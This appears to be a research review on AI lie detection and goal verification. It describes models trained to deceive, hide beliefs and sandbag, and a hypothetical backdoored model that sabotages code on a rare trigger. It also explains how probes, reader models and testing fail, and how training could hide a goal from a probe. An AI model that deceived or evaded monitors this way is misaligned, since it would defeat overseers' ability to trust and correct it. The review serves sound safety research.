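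Belief is harder to establish in models that researchers have trained to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe this, or it may say it by reflex, and in either case it isn't lying. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Asking the models doesn't settle whether they hold these beliefs, because Llama 3.3 70B, the usual starting point for these models, falsely confessed to hidden behaviours on 17.5–20% of questions about them before anyone had trained it to have them.

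Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to mention the hidden belief in the reasoning they write before answering. One was trained to believe that the user was a woman, and it used feminine endings when translating the user's sentence into French. When asked about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew and should deny knowing, and then denied it. This is much better evidence of belief, but proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. So researchers can test a new detector only on lies that some other method can catch.

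### Training a probe to detect deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes the standard method for training a probe to detect lies. Researchers give a model the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and insert a reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They then repeat this with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They discard the activations for the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on the reply only up to about "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false. The remaining words of the reply are the same in both versions, so the probe can only learn differences caused by the instruction.

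Researchers score a new reply by averaging the probe's output over all the reply's tokens. They usually set the cut-off so that the probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced this recipe in 2025. They trained their probe on simple facts, but its AUROC was above 0.96 on replies that concealed insider trading and on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They also reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the code had mistakenly set the cut-off using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught in a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC figures don't depend on a cut-off, so the mistake doesn't affect them, but they may not hold for other models. When Natarajan and colleagues trained the same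 kind of probe on the smaller Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC for sandbagging was 0.518, about the same as guessing.

### Many kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues released a much broader test, Liars' Bench, later in 2025. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies by four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets. Al Zami and colleagues report how the standard probe did on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. These are the AUROCs for six of the datasets:

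| What the model lies about | Probe at layer 20 | Probe at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, after an instruction to lie | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| The answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 |

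An AUROC of 0.12 is far worse than guessing, because an honest reply outscores a lie 88% of the time. Reversing the scores would give 0.88, but only someone who already knew which replies were lies would know to reverse them. Moving the probe to layer 40 fixes this problem but creates another with insider trading.

Even at layer 40, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge at the usual cut-off. A probe with a high AUROC can still fail this way when its cut-off comes from other data, as in the made-up supermarket example with the higher baseline.

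The same reversal occurs with another model and other training data. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained five kinds of probe on a different collection of lies and tested them on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. On denials of hazardous knowledge, the AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.19. Yet a probe trained on half of that dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, reached about 0.95 on the other half. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these lies, but probes trained on other lies tended to rank them as more honest than truthful answers. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations didn't solve the problem, and the resulting probes were never the best on any dataset.

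Some of the low scores may be due to wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check Llama's answers to the hazardous multiple-choice questions, and it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels.

### The wording of a denial

The 0.94 in the table is also less impressive than it looks. Of Llama's 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, 125 deny knowing the answer, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Someone who called every denial a lie, without looking at any activations, would get an AUROC of

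$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{125}{139} - \frac{135}{2000}\right) \approx 0.92$$

Al Zami and colleagues found that wording also explains much of the success of another kind of detector. They had a model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then subtracted the honest characters' average activations from the deceptive characters' to get a "persona direction", which requires no labelled lies. A reply's score is how far its activations point in that direction. After they added characters who deny knowledge, both sincerely and insincerely, the direction averaged 0.90 across five Llama datasets, compared with 0.78 for the standard probe at the same layer.

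But a direction built only from the added characters flagged 88% of the lies about hazardous knowledge, 95% of the honest denials, and none of the honest claims to know, so it was detecting denials. The researchers then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, the three main persona directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, while 2.5% of randomly chosen directions scored above 0.73. The result was similar on Qwen and less clear on Gemma, but on Mistral one persona direction beat the random ones.

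A false denial is a denial by a model that knows the answer, so Al Zami and colleagues also looked for a signal of knowledge. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as private details that no one recorded, with the help of an AI assistant. They inserted the same denial after each question and subtracted one set of average activations from the other. On identically worded denials, this "knowledge direction" did better than the persona directions on every model except Gemma:

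| Model | Knowledge direction | Top 2.5% of random directions start at |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma (34 lies) | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The results for Llama and Mistral are promising, but the direction may partly reflect differences between the questions. A text classifier could tell answerable from unanswerable questions 95% of the time without seeing any activations, and the lies and honest denials in the test were also responses to different questions. A model that knows an answer and gives it is honest, so the direction can help only with lies about whether the model knows an answer. On Gemma's instructed lies about facts, its AUROC was 0.28.

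Al Zami and colleagues also tested six detectors with cut-offs set separately for each dataset, so that each detector flagged exactly 1% of the honest replies. The highest share of lies that any detector caught was 47% on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 23% on Mistral and 3% on Qwen. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, even the detector that caught 47% would flag about 21 honest replies for every lie it caught.

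### Is there a common signal underneath?

The most optimistic evidence comes from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*. Activations from different models can't be compared directly, because the models have different numbers of units. Nyoma ran 48 neutral prompts through every model and described each new activation pattern $\mathbf{x}$ by its similarity to each of the patterns $\mathbf{a}_j$ that those prompts produced:

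$$r_j = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{a}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{a}_j\rVert}$$

This gives 48 numbers for any model, so researchers can compare different models, much as a shared film lets them align two brains. Probes trained on one of three small models detected lies in another with an average AUROC of 0.93. When the lies also came from a different kind of prompt, a bluffing game instead of role-play, the average was 0.82. Within one model, a probe trained on English lies had a perfect AUROC of 1 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

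The prompts that asked for lies were about 73 tokens long, compared with 43 for the honest prompts, so Nyoma padded the honest ones with filler. With the padding, transfer between languages stayed perfect. Transfer between the Qwen and SmolLM2 models stayed high, at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma suspects that the filler affects Phi-3 unusually strongly.

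Padding equalises the length of the prompts but not their content. The lie prompts set up a game, while the honest ones asked a plain question, so the probe may have learned to recognise games in five languages. A better comparison in the same paper had the models play a bluffing game or help a teammate with true answers. For this, Nyoma used residual rank, the share of an activation pattern left over after its eight strongest components:

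$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of component $i$. It was higher for the lie on all 24 facts tested in one model and all 11 in another. The idea is that a model which knows the truth and says something else has more going on inside it. That resembles the theory that lying takes a person extra effort, and it has a similar weakness: in the smallest model, honest guesses raised residual rank too.

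Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with instructions for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery. Six of the probes gave similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. When the researchers tested every probe on every type, the probe made for a type was among the three best at detecting it only half the time. This suggests that the probes partly detect a general intent to deceive.

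That shared part did not make a good general detector. Across ten datasets, the standard probe's average AUROC was 0.69, and the best single replacement reached 0.72. Picking the best probe for each dataset gave 0.80, but this is inflated because the researchers chose the probes and tested them on the same data. The standard probe also flagged harmless fiction, and it flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive after a prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation. The probe may have detected that the model was departing from its role.

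Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, help to explain why a shared signal can be hard to use. They broke down a small Llama model's activations during role-played deception into 100 components. A probe that used all of them had an AUROC of 0.71 on reports about insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging. Restricting it to about 15 components raised these to 0.93 and 0.83, but they needed labelled lies from the new dataset to choose the components. When a language model chose from descriptions instead, the results were 0.88 and 0.66. So there seems to be a signal that transfers, but ordinary training mixes it with features of the particular lies in the training data.

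### Probes at work in Gemini

Probes do much better at narrower tasks. Google has deployed them in its Gemini models to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The probes run on activations that the model computes anyway, so they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt.

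| Errors | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as reader |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42% | 21% |

Using the probe for most prompts and Flash for the 8% on which the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error, with mistakes weighted by their seriousness, than using either alone.

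A standard probe that averaged over all tokens also transferred poorly to very long prompts, missing 99% of the attacks hidden in them. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 99,900 score 0, the average is 0.01. The chosen probe instead uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, and it missed 3%. Kramár and colleagues could find and fix this failure because experts can read a prompt and decide whether it contains a request for an attack, without having to establish what the model believes.

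### Reading the model's reasoning instead

The main alternative to a probe for detecting lies is a second model that reads what the first one wrote, including its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues compared the two methods on 31 open-weight models that they had prompted to lie about trivia. The second model was usually better than the probe on models that reason in writing. For example, on GLM-5.1 its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies) was 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the standard probe. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out separate reasoning, the second model scored 0.53 and the probe 0.84.

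The gap widened on the 13 models trained to hide a belief. The reader's balanced accuracy was 0.82, while the standard probe's median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52. A new probe, which reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" answer to whether it lied in its last message, did better, at 0.65. This probe scored 0.85 when a model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so training seems to have made the behaviour harder to detect.

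The comparison favours the reader, since Cooney and colleagues kept only lies whose written reasoning revealed what the model believed. If a model lied without writing its reasons down, the reader would have little evidence to use. A probe would be most useful then, but researchers would also have the most trouble confirming that the model was lying. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help as one tool among several in an audit.

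### How far the comparison with brain scans goes

The standard probe is trained on a model told to pretend, just as fMRI lie detectors were trained on volunteers told to lie. In both cases, performance dropped or could not be determined when the lies were not instructed. Both methods may also mistake other things for deception, such as memory or effort in a brain scan, or a denial, a game or a piece of fiction in a language model.

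The measurements, however, are far better than those from brain scans. Laken could not say whether Semrau had answered any single question truthfully, whereas a probe scores each reply separately and without scanner noise. Researchers can also collect hundreds of lies and honest replies with identical wording. Al Zami and colleagues exposed the persona directions this way. Researchers can also test whether a direction affects behaviour. Adding a persona direction to Llama's activations reduced how often it disclosed an awkward fact from 48% to 20%, though it may have done this by changing the model's manner of speaking. When Nyoma added a lie direction to a small Qwen model, the model produced nonsense or expressed uncertainty, but never told a plausible lie.

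Detecting lies is harder in AI models than in people in two respects. A defendant accused of fraud normally has some belief about what he did, while a model trained to say false things may have none. A developer can also train a model against a detector, deliberately or by accident, through thousands of rounds of feedback that a suspect could not get from a brain scanner. Nyoma found that models' lies remained detectable when a prompt told the models to make them sound natural, but neither Nyoma nor Cooney and colleagues trained models to evade detection.

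## Does the brain evidence support verifying an AI system's goals?

Goal verification means establishing what a system will pursue, including in situations where nobody has tested it. The work on brains suggests an appealing argument that researchers could do this without knowing how the system works:

1. Researchers have read intentions, values and other motivational states from brains without knowing the mechanisms that produce them.
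2. The conditions that made this possible also hold for AI systems, or better ones do.
3. If a readout is right in the cases that researchers have tested, they can trust it in cases that they haven't.

If all three premises are true, researchers can verify an AI system's goals without understanding how the system works. But the brain research supports some of the premises much better than others.

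### What researchers have read from brains

Researchers have predicted motivational states from brain activity. They have also identified, more accurately than chance, which of two calculations someone was preparing to do, and have turned attempted speech into text with up to 99% of the words correct. They did this without a full account of how neurons produce these states. Del Pinal and Nathan argue more generally that researchers can infer a mental process from brain data even when their models of the mechanism are only partly developed.

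"Reading" brain activity can mean more than predicting from it. *What Decoding Can't Do* (Weiskopf, 2021) separates predictive inferences, which treat brain activity only as evidence that a mental process is occurring, from functional ones, which treat it as more than evidence. For example, a rash can be good evidence of measles even if it doesn't cause the fever. The argument about AI needs more than prediction, because it relies on the readout being accurate in new situations.

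In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) examine what they call the "decoder's dictum", the idea that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. The usual argument is that the brain stores information in patterns across many neurons, and that later neurons read those patterns by taking weighted sums. A linear classifier also takes a weighted sum, so, the argument goes, the brain can probably read whatever the classifier can.

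Ritchie and colleagues think this is wrong, because a linear classifier will use any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain ignores. Their best example is motion perception. Most neurons in the visual area V5 respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet in one fMRI study, decoders identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5. Anyone who used decoding accuracy to find the brain's specialised motion area would therefore have chosen V1 instead of V5.

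A decoder can also succeed when it is based on the wrong form of the code. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. This worked because a systematic mapping connects the two number systems, even though they are different.

One could defend the dictum by requiring that the decoded signal also predict behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues reply that V1 activity can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, perhaps only because it influences the later processing that determines what the person reports. They see stronger evidence when the structure of the activity matches the structure of behaviour. In two studies of how people categorise objects, people responded faster when the pattern in their brain lay further from the classifier's boundary between the categories. Ritchie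 and colleagues say that even this does not settle what the brain represents.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends a narrower inference, in which a pattern represents only what the rest of the system can decode from it. A toad is more likely to eat when flies are around, but its brain may be able to decode only "small black dot". Similarly, an observer might decode "the user is satisfied" from a language model whose later layers decode only "the answer is long and polite". The two descriptions would no longer match if a user wanted a short answer. Heemskerk's restriction makes the inference much safer, but it requires researchers to understand part of the mechanism, because they have to find out what the later stages can decode.

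Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) conclude more modestly that successful decoding shows the information is present in a format the decoder can use. Brain-computer interfaces, which decode intentions most accurately, need nothing more. Ritchie and colleagues note that the engineers who build them don't draw conclusions about neural function from what they can decode.

### Ripe apples and red ones

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, list four things that researchers can show about a neural response. It can be *sensitive* to a feature (it carries information about the feature), *specific* to it (little else changes the response), *invariant* to other features, and *functional* (the brain uses it). Decoding accuracy mainly measures sensitivity:

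$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

Here $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about the feature $s$, in bits, and $I(s;r)$ is how much of that uncertainty the response $r$ removes.

Their running example is a brain response that seems to represent the ripeness of apples but really represents colour. Suppose that an experimenter uses 50 ripe apples, 40 of them red, and 50 unripe ones, 40 of them green. A response that tracks colour perfectly will predict ripeness with 80% accuracy, for a sensitivity of about 0.28. The experimenter can expose the mistake by looking only at red apples, where the response says nothing about ripeness. Pohl and colleagues call this test conditional sensitivity:

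$$\frac{I(s;r\mid n)}{H(s\mid n)}$$

where $n$ is the other feature, here colour. With these apples it is 0/0.72, or zero.

But if every ripe apple is red and every unripe one is green, the response predicts ripeness perfectly, and the test gives 0/0. More data from that orchard could not reveal the mistake. A probe for "wants to help the user" would have the same problem if, in all the data, the models that wanted to help were also the ones that expected a high score for helping.

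A further problem is that representations of goals can occur independently of the state of the world, as Pohl and colleagues note. Their framework covers only representations that carry information about that state. An experimenter can check a representation of an apple's ripeness by cutting the apple open, but a goal may concern something that doesn't exist and never will.

So the first premise is true if "read" means "predicted". It is often unsettled whether the decoded patterns represent the states. The experiments also covered only quite limited states, such as a calculation to do in the next few seconds, a reach or an amount of juice. None read a goal that someone had kept for years and hidden from everyone else.

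### Better access, worse labels

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes and wants. Nobody could do this with a real person, because nobody has all those facts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers can come close to having them for an AI system, because they can know its structure, weights and activations, and find out what it would do under many conditions. They can also repeat an input exactly, so they don't need to pool trials to reduce noise the way Haynes and colleagues did.

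Intervening is also easier in an artificial network than in a brain, where neuroscientists can do it only crudely. When Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that respond most to one direction of motion, reports of the perceived direction shifted towards it. In a network, researchers can change a single variable. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. When they edited its activations so that a probe decoded a white tile on one square instead of a black one, the network's moves suited the edited board.

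Such edits can change less than they appear to. Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But according to Chalmers, the edited model did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Similarly, an edit to a goal could easily work for some prompts and not for others.

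Researchers can also break a network's activity into cleaner units than voxels. Chalmers describes a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse auto-encoder on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. This second network re-expressed the model's activations as a much longer list of 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. When the researchers amplified a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge, but other bridges could also activate the unit.

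Knowing which concepts are active in a system is still a long way from knowing its goals. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. It could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers knew which, they would still need to know whether the system wanted this to happen, believed that it was happening, or was only supposing it for the sake of argument. A readout that confused a belief about a war with a desire for one would mislead researchers about the system's goals.

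The greatest disadvantage in reading a model's goals is the lack of ground truth. In the brain experiments, the labels came from the answer a volunteer chose, the juice a monkey took or the sentence on a screen. There is no comparable record of the goals a model acquired in training. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals without independent information about what those goals are.

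Researchers can get labels by training a model to have a known goal, but the training may not fully work, as with the model that Højmark and colleagues trained to please users. A goal instilled deliberately may also look different inside the network from one that emerged by accident over a long training run, and accidental goals most need checking.

Moving a readout to a new model is also difficult, because models can differ in architecture and size. Giving both models the same inputs can help researchers align them, as it does with brains. Lee and Kondor transferred safety monitors from the language model Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labelled examples from Mistral-7B. Their method aligns only the directions that the probes can detect, and lets researchers see when the alignment doesn't cover something a monitor needs. This is encouraging for properties that both models represent, but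 it would be much harder to transfer a readout for a goal that only the new model has.

Training can also change what a probe reads. A patient's neurons drift too, but not because the decoder is working. Suppose a goal shows up in two units, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a probe reads only $x_1$. If developers penalise the model whenever $x_1$ is high, training can reduce the penalty to zero either by removing the goal or by keeping it only in $x_2$. The probe gives the same reassuring result in both cases, and keeping the goal may require a smaller change to the network. Training can probably weaken a probe even without such a penalty, as Cooney and colleagues' results on models trained to hide a belief suggest.

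Researchers can observe and manipulate an AI system much better than a brain, but they usually have worse labels for the goals they want to read. More precise recordings can't make up for this, because they only help a probe predict the labels it was trained on, even when those labels are wrong.

### Two models and a rare trigger

The third premise is the weakest. Consider two models that write software for a company. The first always tries to write secure code. The second is a copy with one extra unit, which makes it insert a security hole whenever a request mentions a certain supplier and also carries a date after January 2028. Let $a$ be 1 if the supplier's name appears and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the date is late enough and 0 otherwise. Both models already compute $a$ and $b$, because names and dates matter in ordinary software. The extra unit computes

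$$h = \max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

| Supplier named ($a$) | Late date ($b$) | Extra unit ($h$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

On any request that doesn't have both features, $h$ is zero and adds nothing to the rest of the network, so every other activation is the same in both models, and so is the code they write. A probe on any later layer will give both models identical scores, however well it is trained.

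Chalmers's distinction between occurrent and dispositional attitudes helps explain this. An occurrent attitude is active now, and in a neural network it would be in the activations. A dispositional attitude is inactive most of the time, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and it would be in the weights. A probe reads activations, so if a goal is purely dispositional until the trigger arrives, the probe can't detect it before then.

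Lee and Kondor's theorem about matching probes leads to a similar conclusion for models that aren't copies of each other. The theorem covers only the inputs on which the two models' output scores are identical, so the models could process other inputs completely differently.

A model with a real hidden goal, though, might keep checking for an opportunity to act on it, and those checks could leave a trace in its activations even on ordinary requests. Anthropic's monitor detected signs of grader awareness in training episodes where the model's written reasoning never mentioned grading, so internal signals can reveal things that the text doesn't. This is the best reason to look inside a model, but it doesn't guarantee that every goal leaves a trace.

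### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose that researchers test a readout on 3,000 requests, chosen independently and at random from ordinary use, and that it never misses. Here a miss means that the model pursues a different goal on that request and the readout fails to show it. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

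So the researchers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. For a model that handles 10 million requests a day, that could mean up to 10,000 misses a day.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose the supplier and the late date occur together in one ordinary request out of a million. The chance that 3,000 tests include even one such request is about 0.3%. Someone who initially put the chance of having the second model at 10% would put it at 9.97% after the tests. Testers would need about three million random requests for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. At 10 million requests a day, the second model would sabotage about ten.

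If the researchers test only on real requests from 2026, the trigger may never occur, in which case even a billion clean tests wouldn't rule it out. The same problem arises if an attacker knows the trigger and chooses when to use it.

All science generalises from tested cases to untested ones, but this requires good reasons to think the two are alike. An engineer who tests a few samples of steel can trust the rest of the batch because the strength of steel depends on things like its composition, not on whether anyone is testing it. A model, however, may be able to distinguish a test from real use, and its training may have favoured behaving differently in each.

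Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives another reason for caution. Freeborn argues that neural networks often capture real patterns, but that their competence tends to consist of fragments, each reliable in its own area, rather than a few general principles. The paper is about understanding, not goals, but if goals have a similar structure, a readout that was right about one fragment could be wrong about another.

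The brain research doesn't support the third premise, because its biggest successes didn't rely on it. People used the speech implants for the task the decoders were trained on, and could see when the words were wrong. A company can check a neuroforecast against sales. When researchers tested decoders in new contexts, the results varied. Decoders of intentions to open or place a carton did not clearly transfer from breakfast to the supermarket, while decoders trained on spoken stories also worked on silent films. In each case, researchers learned whether the decoder transferred by testing it in the new context, which they could do only because they had some way of knowing the right answer there.

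The argument therefore does not show that researchers can verify an AI system's goals. It does support the more limited claim that, on inputs like those where researchers have checked the readouts, readouts can provide evidence about what a system is pursuing.

### How much of the mechanism does verification need?

Some researchers are optimistic about reading an AI system's internal activity at a high level. Representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues set out in 2023, studies patterns across many units instead of single neurons or circuits. Researchers look for the pattern that goes with a concept such as honesty, then monitor or adjust it. In the most optimistic view, they could learn to read goals well enough without working out the underlying calculations, just as people judge each other's goals without knowing neuroscience.

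Chalmers describes a complete readout, which he calls thought logging, using the example of a system playing chess. The log would record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. He argues that such explanations give a system's reasons and capture general patterns that a list of calculations would miss. However, he doesn't claim that a thought log would be enough for safety. He thinks there are usually several useful ways to explain a system, and that an algorithmic explanation will often predict its behaviour better.

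A thought log would also need a rule for deciding what counts as a goal. Chalmers discusses a classic rule that says, roughly, that a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Under this rule, the same behavior can fit many combinations of belief and desire. A model that writes secure code may want the code to be secure, or it may want approval and believe that secure code earns it. Højmark and colleagues separated such cases by changing what the model believed, but a log of the model's ordinary activity would not change its beliefs.

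Other researchers think that verifying an AI system's goals requires understanding the mechanism behind its behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and that standard behavioural methods are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. In the example of the two models, a researcher who found the extra unit could see from its weights that it activates only when a request contains both the supplier and the late date. She could then write one such request and watch the model sabotage the code, instead of running three million random tests.

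That unit is hard to find among billions of weights. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more critical, citing exhaustive studies of toy models that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. It also reports that the circuits researchers find in larger models can vary with minor choices in the experiment. Unlike a complete mechanism, which would cover every input, a partial one could leave out the part that matters.

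The third position is that readouts are one kind of evidence, to be used alongside behaviour. Neuroscientists combined evidence in this way to argue that V1 represents the orientation of edges. According to Pohl and colleagues, neuroscientists measured how individual neurons respond to different orientations, decoded orientation from groups of neurons, and showed that V1 activity predicts which orientation a monkey will report even when the image contains none, all over several studies. The last result is hard to explain if the brain ignores the signal. Barez and colleagues likewise want to use mechanistic evidence and behavioural tests together.

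How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of models with a dangerous goal, and readouts also miss 20%. If the failures are independent, only 4% of those models get past both. If both methods miss the same models, 20% still get through, and the second method makes researchers more confident without catching any more models. With the rare trigger, behavioural tests and probes fail together because both depend on an input the researchers never tried.

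A probe that keeps running after release, as Google's do in Gemini, has a chance of detecting the trigger when it arrives, because the extra unit is then active and can be read. But the probe would have to recognise a state that was absent from its training data, and do so before the company used the code.
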